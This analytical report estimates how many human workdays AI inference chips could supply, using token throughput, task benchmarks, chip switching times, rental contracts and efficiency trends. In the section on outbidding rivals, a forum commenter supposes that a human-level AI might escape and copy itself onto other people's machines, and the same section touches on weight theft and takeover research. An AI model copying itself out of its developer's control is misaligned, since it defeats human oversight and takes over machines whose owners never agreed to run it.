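The two are equal at about 870 requests. Up to that point, every added request raises the rack's total output. Beyond it, the arithmetic is already at its limit, so an added request only slows the others down. By this formula, a rack could run 870 copies at 770 tokens a second each, or 19,000 copies at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI allowed, with the same total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 requests, because longer texts add arithmetic faster than they add data to move.

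Epoch AI also accounted for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large model to check. This can triple the speed of generating text but doesn't speed up processing the input, so it raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With it, a GB200 rack could in theory generate about 640,000 tokens a second when requests are short.

Real systems are slower. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, from a SemiAnalysis benchmark. The predictions fit best when they assumed that chips reach 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, and that every token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. These corrections lowered the estimate for a rack to 400,000 tokens a second. The tests with the highest output used much less than a full rack, so this estimate is an extrapolation.

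Together, all 48,000 racks would produce 20 billion output tokens a second with short inputs, 6 billion with medium ones and 0.5 billion with the longest. They would probably produce fewer tokens running a leading model. Epoch AI guessed from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and a larger model needs more arithmetic and more data for each token.

### How many tokens make a day's work

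In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference. At realistic efficiency, those chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures suggested a total in the lower part of that range. ChatGPT handled around 4 billion messages a day, and if each came to 4,000 tokens and other software that used OpenAI's models added a quarter, the total would be 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

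Most writers convert tokens into workers by starting from how fast people handle words. The table converts the speeds they commonly use into tokens per eight-hour day, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

| Human activity | Speed | Tokens in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 words a minute | 33,000 |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner's figure) | 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 |
| Reading | 238 words a minute | 152,000 |
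| Thinking | 380 words a minute | 243,000 |
| Thinking, speaking and writing together (Davidson's deliberately high figure) | 10 tokens a second | 288,000 |

Epoch AI based its estimate of a worker's output on thinking, because people think much more than they say or write, and rounded the result to 240,000 tokens a day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by that number gives about 80 million workers.

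This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which we can't test by measuring how fast people think. Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate from software tasks that METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, a person's eight-hour workday would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

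Epoch AI combined both methods and estimated a median of 7 million worker equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. With the roughly 870,000 H100e that served OpenAI's customers at the end of 2025, the median would be nearly 13 million.

### Five million workers or seven billion

The table uses the same conversions to show how many worker equivalents the 48,000 racks would provide if they ran Kimi K2.6 all day.

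| Input per request | 240,000 tokens per workday | 800,000 tokens per workday | 8 million tokens per workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 216 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 180 million | 54 million | 5.4 million |

With short inputs, the racks generate 20 billion tokens a second, or 1.7 quadrillion a day. At 240,000 tokens per workday, that is the work of 7.2 billion people, about twice the world's workforce. With the longest inputs, they generate 43 trillion tokens a day, which is the work of only 5.4 million people if each workday takes 8 million tokens.

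The length of the input changes the answer 40-fold, and the number of tokens in a workday changes it 33-fold. But much of the effect of input length comes from Epoch AI's simplifying assumption that every request is a single exchange, which means the chips have to read all of its input from the beginning. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that an agent adds the result of each tool it uses to the conversation, and the model then receives the whole conversation again for the next step. If the operator has kept the KV cache, the chips need to read only the new part. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reported OpenRouter data in which about 85 percent of usage involved cached inputs.

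When the chips can reuse the caches, memory bandwidth becomes the main limit for long texts. In the earlier example, a rack runs about 1,000 copies with 128,000 tokens of text each. At 35 tokens a second per copy, all 48,000 racks could write about 1.7 billion tokens a second, more than three times Epoch AI's figure for the longest inputs. Drafting could raise this further. Reusing the caches shrinks the gap in output between short and long inputs from 40-fold to about 12-fold, so for agents that do this, the estimate of workers' output depends most on the number of tokens in a workday.

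That number is uncertain partly because sources count different tokens. The supply figures include only output. In its October study, Epoch AI also priced GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens per task as output, but METR's published records give one total for each run, without separating input from output. If the totals include input, the number of output tokens per workday is much lower, and the smallest figures in the table are too small.

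The share of tokens that are output varies widely. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that the median call to a coding agent at the software company JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. *Tokenomics* (2026) tested a system in which several GPT-5 agents design, write and review software together, and found that input was only 54 percent of the tokens. A workday of 8 million tokens could thus include about 20,000 tokens of output or 3.7 million. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, quotes a ratio between these from RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, where agents read 29 million tokens and wrote about 500,000 in an average eight-hour run. At that ratio, 8 million tokens would include about 135,000 of output.

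### What agents used in 2026

Agents now complete much longer tasks than GPT-5 did in METR's tests. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, an agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 10 to 85 working days. By that estimate, the model did the equivalent of a day of human work for every $3 to $25 spent.

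The price also allows a rough estimate of the number of tokens. In its supply study, Epoch AI calculated that $300 spent on Opus 4.7 would buy about 5 million output tokens along with the usual input. At that rate, $251 would buy about 4.2 million output tokens, or 50,000 to 420,000 per day of human work. The estimate from human thinking speed, 240,000, is within this range, but the whole range estimated from METR's tasks is above it. This suggests that the 8-million-token workday is too pessimistic when only output tokens are counted, at least for programming.

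Rebuilding gotree is a favorable case, however. The agent could test its work against an exact target, and its best version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The model may also have seen the original code in training, although Epoch AI found that memorization did not explain most of the benchmark's results. Other programs remained unsolved, and one of the largest runs took 19 days and cost $2,600.

Less tidy work probably takes more tokens. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* estimates that, for some current work, analysts' and programmers' agents use between the low millions and low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. If that range includes input tokens, it agrees fairly well with the gotree estimate. At 25 input tokens per output token, 10 million tokens would include about 385,000 output tokens.

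A conversion rate that is right on average can still be far off for a particular task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real programming problems, four times each. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Experts' estimates of how long a person would need were a weak guide to token use. About 7 percent of the problems they expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

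Using more tokens did not reliably help, either. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off. In the most expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. If a million copies worked this way, many of their tokens would add nothing to the result.

A better model may not need many fewer tokens per task. The UK AI Security Institute tested models released between April 2025 and April 2026 with budgets of up to 30 million tokens per attempt in its main tests and 100 million in a simulated cyberattack. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks compared and were more reliable on five. The newer models needed fewer output tokens per solved task on only four, and those savings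 were uneven. A capability jump may therefore expand the range of work that counts toward a worker equivalent more than it increases the number of worker equivalents.

### Other ways to count

Two writers on an online forum used five methods to estimate how many copies of an AI could run once it could do nearly anything a human professional can. All five divide the available computing power by the amount needed to do one person's work, but the estimates range from tens of thousands to billions.

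The least favored method assumes that every later model will have the same ratio of training computation to computation used per token at inference as GPT-3. A model that took a thousand times as much computation to train would then take a thousand times as much to run, so the number of copies would never change. Another method uses the computing power of the human brain as a guide.

Two of the other methods show that the number of workers depends heavily on how much computing power each token takes. The more optimistic method assumes this amount stays constant. Based on user numbers, ChatGPT was writing an estimated 9 million tokens a second in 2024, which equals the output of 900,000 workers at 10 tokens a second each. With 10,000 times as much computing power, it would equal the output of 9 billion workers.

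For the other method, they started from an estimate that an H100 running GPT-4 could generate 256 tokens a second. They assumed that a model in 2030 would have 100 times as many parameters and that an H100 running it would generate 2.56 tokens a second. A company with 102 million H100e could then generate 261 million tokens a second, enough for 26 million workers. The two methods' results differ by a factor of about 350, and a factor of 100 comes from whether each token is assumed to take the same compute as before or 100 times as much.

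The fifth method adjusts the others for how much a model achieves with each token. An ability per token of 0.001 means that the model needs 1,000 tokens for what a person does with one. The writers explained this correctly, but their formula divides by the ability when it should multiply:

worker equivalents = (computing power ÷ computing power per worker) × ability per token

At an ability of 0.001, the 26 million workers become 26,000. The formula as printed would give 26 billion. Epoch AI's two conversions contain the same adjustment. If a person's day of work equals 240,000 tokens and GPT-5 needs 0.8 to 8 million for the same work, its ability per token is between 0.03 and 0.3. For Opus 4.7 on gotree, the figure would be between 0.6 and 5.

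*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) makes a separate estimate that starts from the speed of a running agent. It assumes that one digital employee writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week and that reading takes no compute, because of caching. An eight-chip server could write 3,000 tokens a second at full load but would average half that because demand varies, so it could support 15 digital employees at once. With 3.6 million H200s available for inference, the world could support about 6.8 million at once. Since the chips can run all day, they could cover three times that many eight-hour shifts a day.

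Dividing each estimate by the number of chips makes estimates from different dates easier to compare. The table shows how many eight-hour workdays one H100e could do every 24 hours. For the supply study, the table counts the 48,000 racks as 8 million H100e, or 40 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Human workdays per H100e per day |
|---|---|
| Supply study, short inputs and 240,000 tokens per workday | 900 |
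| OpenAI's inference chips, October 2025 | 15 (0.8 to 600) |
| Agents writing 100 tokens a second | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 rebuilding gotree | 3 to 27 |
| Supply study, long inputs and 8 million tokens per workday | 0.7 |

The gotree figure uses the September 2026 rent of $3.28 an hour for an H100. At that rent, $3 to $25 per human workday would rent one for 0.9 to 7.7 hours. Anthropic's price includes profit, so the chips could probably do somewhat more. As a cross-check, Milkweed estimated from older METR data that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, or 6 workdays a day. But that calculation used a much higher rent. At $3.28 an hour, the same spending would rent the chip for nearly two hours, so the estimate would fall below 2 workdays a day.

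The estimates based on real tasks or running agents span a much narrower range than the supply study's. At 3 to 27 workdays per H100e, the chips that served OpenAI's customers at the end of 2025 could do the work of roughly 3 to 23 million people. All the world's working chips at the end of 2026, about 35 million H100e, could do the work of 100 to 950 million people, compared with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide. These totals assume that all the work suits AI as well as gotree did and that all the chips stay busy.

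### What a worker equivalent leaves out

Worker equivalents cover only tasks the model can do, and most jobs also include tasks it can't, so a million worker equivalents could not take over a million jobs. If a model can draft a contract but not negotiate it, ten times as many copies will produce more drafts, but a person will still have to negotiate each contract.

Difficult problems also can't be divided neatly into workdays. In a July note on measuring AI agents, METR (2026) observed that agents usually do better than people on a small budget, while people do better on a large one. It proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become the better value. Its example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor, for each 1 percent improvement. METR gave six models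 up to $10,000 each to improve the program further, and their horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, according to The Decoder. Beyond that, another $1,000 of tokens would achieve less than $1,000 of human work. A conversion rate from shorter tasks would therefore overstate what many copies could do on a problem like this, although METR did not test the newest models.

Failed attempts raise the cost of each success:

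tokens per success = tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose a model succeeds half the time, the level METR usually uses in its measurements. If software can recognize a correct answer, the model can retry until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average and so halves the number of worker equivalents. Without such a check, a person has to find the failures, and the number of people available may limit the work more than the chips do. Errors also accumulate over a long job. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95 percent of the time will complete all of them only 36 percent of the time. METR noted that an improvement from 95 to 100 percent can be worth far more than one from 40 to 45 percent.

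The number of worker equivalents also differs from the number of copies. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. If one person's workday is equivalent to 240,000 tokens, that copy does the work of nearly 13 people, but if it is equivalent to 8 million, the copy does less than half of one person's work. A million copies could therefore amount to 13 million workers or 380,000. Part of the copies' advantage comes from working around the clock, which is useful only if there is work for them at night.

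Speed matters when each step depends on the one before. At 35 tokens a second, a copy would take more than 60 hours to write 8 million tokens in sequence, so a person would finish the same job first. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, while an engineer would have needed at least 80 hours.

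Companies often measure how long their agents run or how many tokens they use, but neither shows how much the agents achieve. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift, and the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, according to Tunguz. The median researcher's daily spending on inference had grown from $14 in late March to more than $600, but this does not mean that researchers achieved 40 times as much with AI as in March.

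At JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, their commits rose by only about 10 percent. This understates what the extra tokens achieved, because the engineers also used agents for research, planning and other work that commits don't measure. Even so, a company that doubled its supply of tokens would be unlikely to get twice the output from the same staff.

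Estimates of how long a person would have needed to do the same work can overstate the time AI saves. Epoch AI had AI models judge the work of 41 main contributors to the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By the models' estimates, on 8 percent of the days when a person contributed in the second quarter of 2026, that person submitted work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats such estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build it differently. Worker equivalents therefore include some work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

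## How quickly existing chips can be switched to a new model

How much work a new model could do depends on how many chips run it. A laboratory could switch its own chips within hours or days. Renting a large data center would take weeks, even if the owner were willing, and most other chips belong to companies that would have to stop using them for their own purposes. The table gives a rough switching time for each group of chips, using OpenAI at the end of 2025 as an example.

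| Chips | Size (H100e) | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Serving OpenAI's customers | 870,000 | Hours |
| OpenAI's research and training | 870,000 | Hours to days |
| One large rented data center | 276,000 | 4 to 8 weeks |
| All other working chips in the world | 10 to 14 million | Months to years |

OpenAI could have doubled the number of chips running a new model by stopping everything else it used its chips for. A laboratory that used 44 percent of its chips for inference could increase the number by a factor of 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.44). Any larger increase would require other companies' chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so taking over all the others would have multiplied its supply by another 7 to 10.

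That second factor has probably shrunk. If OpenAI has about 7 million of the world's 35 million H100e at the end of 2026, as the growth rates given earlier suggest, taking all the rest would multiply its supply by only 5.

### The laboratory's own chips

The first step is to copy the weights onto the chips. Suppose the weights take up 5 terabytes, as in Dean's example, and a rack of chips can receive 10 gigabytes a second. Copying the weights to one rack takes a little over eight minutes. That rack can then pass them to a second, and the two can pass them to two more, so the number of racks with the weights doubles every eight minutes or so. The chips that served OpenAI's customers at the end of 2025 would fill about 5,200 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. After thirteen doublings, all of them would have the weights, just under two hours after copying began.

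The developer also has to decide what to do with tasks in progress. The new model can't use the old one's KV caches, because their contents depend on the weights, so a copy that takes over a task has to process all of the task's text from the start. For a long agent task, it may be easier to let the old model finish.

Some chips may have to keep running the old model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when a question touches on certain dangerous topics (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This happens in less than 5 percent of sessions, so it needs few chips. Serving customers who have built products around an old model and want time to test the new one probably needs more.

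An event that month gives some idea of how fast a developer can turn a model off and on. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company disabled both for everyone late on June 12. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Moving chips back to the model seems to have taken no more than about a day. A first launch would probably take longer, because Anthropic had already served the model for three days in June and had more than two weeks to prepare to restore it.

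Switching chips that are training a model takes a little more work. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so they can stop it, use the chips to run copies for a week, and then continue from where they left off. This delays the next model by a week and stops any experiments that used the same chips. A laboratory that does more research can free more chips this way. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, running copies for customers and as AI researchers takes only 19 percent of the company's chips, so using all its chips to run copies would multiply the number of copies by about five.

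A cluster that is poorly suited to training can still work well for inference. When many chips train one model, they must keep exchanging results, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. When the chips run a finished model, each rack or server can handle its own requests without waiting for the rest. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, contains three types of Nvidia chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, this mixture made it unsuitable for training SpaceXAI's Grok models, and Anthropic is using it for inference.

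### Renting from other companies

The quickest outside source of chips is probably a cloud company that already sells the laboratory's models. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft customers on chips that OpenAI does not count as its own. Epoch AI guessed that counting these chips would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total. Microsoft already has the software to run the models, so it could load a new one soon after OpenAI supplied the weights.

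Other chips may need new software. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all work differently, and a program written to run fast on one will usually run badly, or not at all, on another. Anthropic can spread its work over all three and AMD's chips. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic described the software that does this as the product of years of investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If a new model has a similar design to the last one, Anthropic may be able to adapt it to each type of chip in days. A laboratory that had only used Nvidia's chips would probably need months to make good use of TPUs.

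The best test so far of renting from a rival is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX for Colossus 1. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would get access to the whole site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the site's capacity at 276,000 H100e and assumes that Anthropic was using it by June 1. That capacity is almost a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The agreement also covered part of a second site, Colossus 2. SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it handed over the chips, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), so Anthropic may not have had all the chips until July.

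Building the same capacity takes much longer. xAI, SpaceXAI's predecessor, was famous for building quickly, but it still needed more than four months to convert an old factory in Memphis and get the first 100,000 H100e working there. It needed about ten more months to reach 276,000.

This rental was easier than most would be because one company controlled the whole site and Anthropic already ran its Claude models on Nvidia chips. SpaceX also had little use for the site, so Anthropic did not have to persuade a competitor to stop something it cared about. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Elon Musk's explanation was that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

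Security concerns did not prevent the deal either, although Anthropic had to run its models in a competitor's building. A company might be more careful with a model that could do much more damage if stolen. It might use only data centers it trusted, or need months to make others secure.

### Contracts

A cloud company can't rent a chip to a new customer if it has already promised that chip to someone else. Anthropic's own contracts give an idea of how long such promises last. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, lists the minimum amounts it must spend, whether or not it uses the chips:

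| Supplier | Minimum spending | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |
| Google | $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |

Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. If another laboratory developed a much better model tomorrow, it would need a deal with Anthropic to get these chips, even if it offered Amazon or Google more money.

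SpaceX's contracts are shorter, but they have become harder to leave. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the deal could have ended by early November. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that by October they had changed the terms so that neither could give notice before January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. A new customer who wanted all those chips in December 2026 would have to wait until the end of May 2027, or pay Anthropic to give them up sooner.

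SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, it could easily give the capacity to other customers because AI chips were scarce. The company was explaining why it did not have to publish the contracts, so it had reason to make replacing Anthropic sound easy. But it did find another customer that month, when Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

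An owner may also want its chips back. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own needs first. Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim its chips if a customer's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. A laboratory with a model that threatened everyone else's business would have even more reason to worry about losing access to chips.

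Signing contracts is much faster than getting chips. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company rushing to meet demand it had not expected. Many of these deals are for chips that do not exist yet. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by June 30, Anthropic had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not started. Its 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom does not start supplying chips until 2027.

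In November, Musk said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX (Seyfferth 2026, *Musk*). That is two thirds of the combined capacity of the 96 large sites Epoch AI was tracking at the time, so SpaceX would have to build most of the 10 gigawatts.

### Could one laboratory outbid everyone else?

The two forum writers who estimated the number of copies by five methods counted mainly the chips in one company's training cluster. They argued that a company with human-level AI would compete fiercely with others for chips and would struggle to get any it had not built itself. A government that developed the AI might refuse to run it on chips outside its own secure facilities.

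One commenter thought this was far too low. A company whose AI could do any remote job could turn computing power directly into revenue, so it could pay more for chips than any other customer. It could keep spending the profits on renting more chips until its AI ran on most of the world's supply. If two companies had such AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AI whichever company won.

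The commenter also thought the AI could spread without the company buying anything. Someone might steal or leak the weights, other companies might develop the same thing, or the AI might escape and copy itself onto other people's machines. The commenter expected these routes and the bidding to put human-level AI on most of the world's chips within months.

A second commenter replied that the company could earn this money only as fast as customers decided to spend it, and that cloud companies could offer only chips that were not already under contract. In the first round of buying, the company would therefore get only a small share of the world's chips, though this might still be a large increase for the company. One of the original writers agreed that contracts would tie up some of the supply. He expected the company to gain access to more chips over time, but did not know how fast.

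The first commenter is right that the profits could be very large. At the early September rent of $3.28 an hour, one H100 costs about $79 a day. The estimates based on Opus 4.7's work on gotree suggest that the chip could do 3 to 27 human workdays of work a day, at least on tasks that suit AI. If customers paid $100 for each workday, the chip would earn $300 to $2,700 a day. Few other uses could match that, and rents could rise to several times their current level before the company stopped making money.

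Doing this with most of the world's chips at once would be much harder. Renting the 28 million H100e that OpenAI is not using at the end of 2026 would cost it $67 billion a month at $3.28 an hour each, about 20 times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. To use them all, OpenAI would have to sell at least 84 million workdays of AI labor every day, mostly to organizations that are slow to adopt AI. The money could also come from investors. Greenblatt and Mallen, two researchers who have written about AI takeover, noted that a developer could buy many more chips after demonstrating what its AI could do, even if it had not yet earned much from it.

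Anthropic went through a milder version of the commenter's scenario in 2026. Demand for its coding agents raised its annualized revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold annual rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company had a strong incentive to rent as many chips as it could, and its spending on computing rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third.

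Spending therefore took two quarters to grow roughly as much as revenue had in one, and part of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or $5.27 an hour for each, which Epoch AI thought might be well above the normal price. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it had received all the capacity, which it expected in December, seven months after the first announcement. At the same price per chip, that would pay for about 800,000 chips, some of which are probably new ones that SpaceX installed during those months.

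Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that chip rents across the market had risen by about 30 percent that year, and it named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. An increase of that size drives away customers who were barely willing to pay the old price, but most others will keep their chips. Companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, and customers with long fixed-price contracts do not have to pay more. A laboratory with human-level AI could offer far more than 30 percent extra, and some customers with long contracts might then agree to sell their share. The laboratory would still have to negotiate with dozens of companies, several of which would be trying to build the same kind of AI.

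Laboratories also hesitate to commit to so many chips. Anthropic has to pay for its chips for years, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). In an updated filing in November, the company listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). A laboratory that planned for 80-fold growth and got tenfold could go bankrupt. Even a company with an extraordinary model would probably want some sales before trying to rent most of the world's chips.

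The second commenter's view therefore fits the evidence better for the first weeks after a jump. A laboratory could use all of its own chips and perhaps rent a quarter as many again. Over a year or two, the first commenter is more likely to be right that very capable AI would take up most of the world's chips, partly because competitors would catch up. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was clearly ahead of the other and that Chinese models were about eight months behind. If the gaps were similar after a jump, a competitor that refused to rent out its chips might soon be running a similar model on them.

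Theft would be much faster than bidding or rediscovery. Anyone with the weights, suitable chips and the right software could start running copies within hours, without asking the developer or signing a contract.

### Limited releases

Developers have sometimes released a new model to only some of their customers because they had too few chips. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had run out of AI chips. Among ChatGPT users, only those who paid $200 a month could use the model at first. Altman said OpenAI would add tens of thousands of chips the following week and then open the model to people who paid $20 a month. In March, OpenAI's new image generator became so popular that the company delayed it for free users and temporarily limited how many images others could make. Both shortages delayed wider access by only days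 or weeks.

It is unclear how much a shortage of chips contributed to the limited release of Claude Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic offered a preview of the model to around 40 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, for defensive cybersecurity work. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was to give them a head start in protecting important software against attacks that such models might make possible. But Anthropic was very short of chips at the time, and serving a large model to many new users would have made the shortage worse. This gave the company a second reason to keep the group small, though not one it would want to publicize.

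Nine weeks after the Mythos preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of the same class for the general public. By then the company had developed safeguards for dangerous questions and had probably been using Colossus 1 for about a week, so outsiders can't tell from the dates whether it had been waiting for the safeguards or the computing capacity.

Later releases give clearer evidence that safety was a real reason for restricting access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so their copies should need about the same number of chips. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone, at $50 per million output tokens, but offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations. A chip shortage can't explain that difference. Anthropic did the same in September, making Fable 5.1 available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to approved users, according to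 its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). A shortage could still have delayed the first public release, but concern about misuse explains why some versions stayed restricted afterward.

In the weeks before the public release, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for their work while almost nobody else could. Second Thoughts described this as a growing advantage for the leading laboratories. A developer that is short of chips can still give its own staff as many copies as they need, because a few thousand employees use far fewer than millions of customers.

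## What a sudden gain in efficiency would do

A laboratory that wants more chips has to rent them or wait for someone to build them, but a more efficient way of running its models would get more work out of the chips it already has. Andrew Trask pointed out in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that a company can install a software improvement the day after someone invents it. New GPUs take months to buy and set up.

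At the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated for the world's capacity to run models, tenfold growth takes almost two years:

ln(10) ÷ ln(3.4) ≈ 1.9 years

A method that cut the computing power needed to run a model tenfold would do so on every compatible chip as soon as the chip's owner installed it.

Improvements that work on an existing model are the fastest to install, but their gains are limited. Real systems already reach about 65 percent of peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of peak memory bandwidth, so even perfect code could raise output only 1.5 to 3.3 times. Operators can also store each weight in fewer bits, but some models already use four, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) noted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* that nobody can go below one. A tenfold gain would therefore probably require training a new model that is smaller or has a different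 design. Once it was trained, anyone with the weights could switch to it within hours.

### Cheaper training and cheaper running

Reducing the compute needed to train a model has very different effects from reducing the compute needed to run it. Suppose a large laboratory has 800,000 H100e for training and another 800,000 for inference, and a small developer has a tenth of each. The laboratory needs 100 days to train a model, and each copy needs one H100e to run. The table shows what happens if either compute requirement falls tenfold.

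| | Before | Training costs a tenth | Running costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory's training time | 100 days | 10 days | 100 days |
| Small developer's training time | 1,000 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| Copies the large laboratory can run | 800,000 | 800,000 | 8 million |
| Copies the small developer can run, once it has the model | 80,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |

If training takes less compute, the small developer has its own version after 100 days instead of almost three years, but the two companies together can still run only 880,000 copies. If running the model takes less compute, the laboratory can add 7.2 million copies at once, while the small developer still has no model unless it gets the weights from someone else.

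In practice the two kinds of gain overlap. Reinforcement learning depends on practice answers that the model writes, so a model that takes less computation to run also takes less to train. If half of the laboratory's training computation went into writing these answers, running the model with a tenth of the computation would cut the training time from 100 days to 55.

Distillation mainly reduces the computation needed to run a model, and Byrnes thinks it explains most of the recent fall in that computation for a given level of ability. But a developer can distill a large model only after someone has trained it, so models with the newest abilities tend to need a lot of computation to run at first.

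### How fast efficiency normally improves

*The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model with a given test score to about a third each year. The estimate uses only models with public weights, which many companies sell at low profit, and excludes the effect of falling hardware prices. At this pace, a tenfold jump in efficiency would equal about two years of normal software progress.

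Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined that estimate with three for training to get about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli was studying whether AI research could accelerate by itself and found that this rate accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all other inputs combined.

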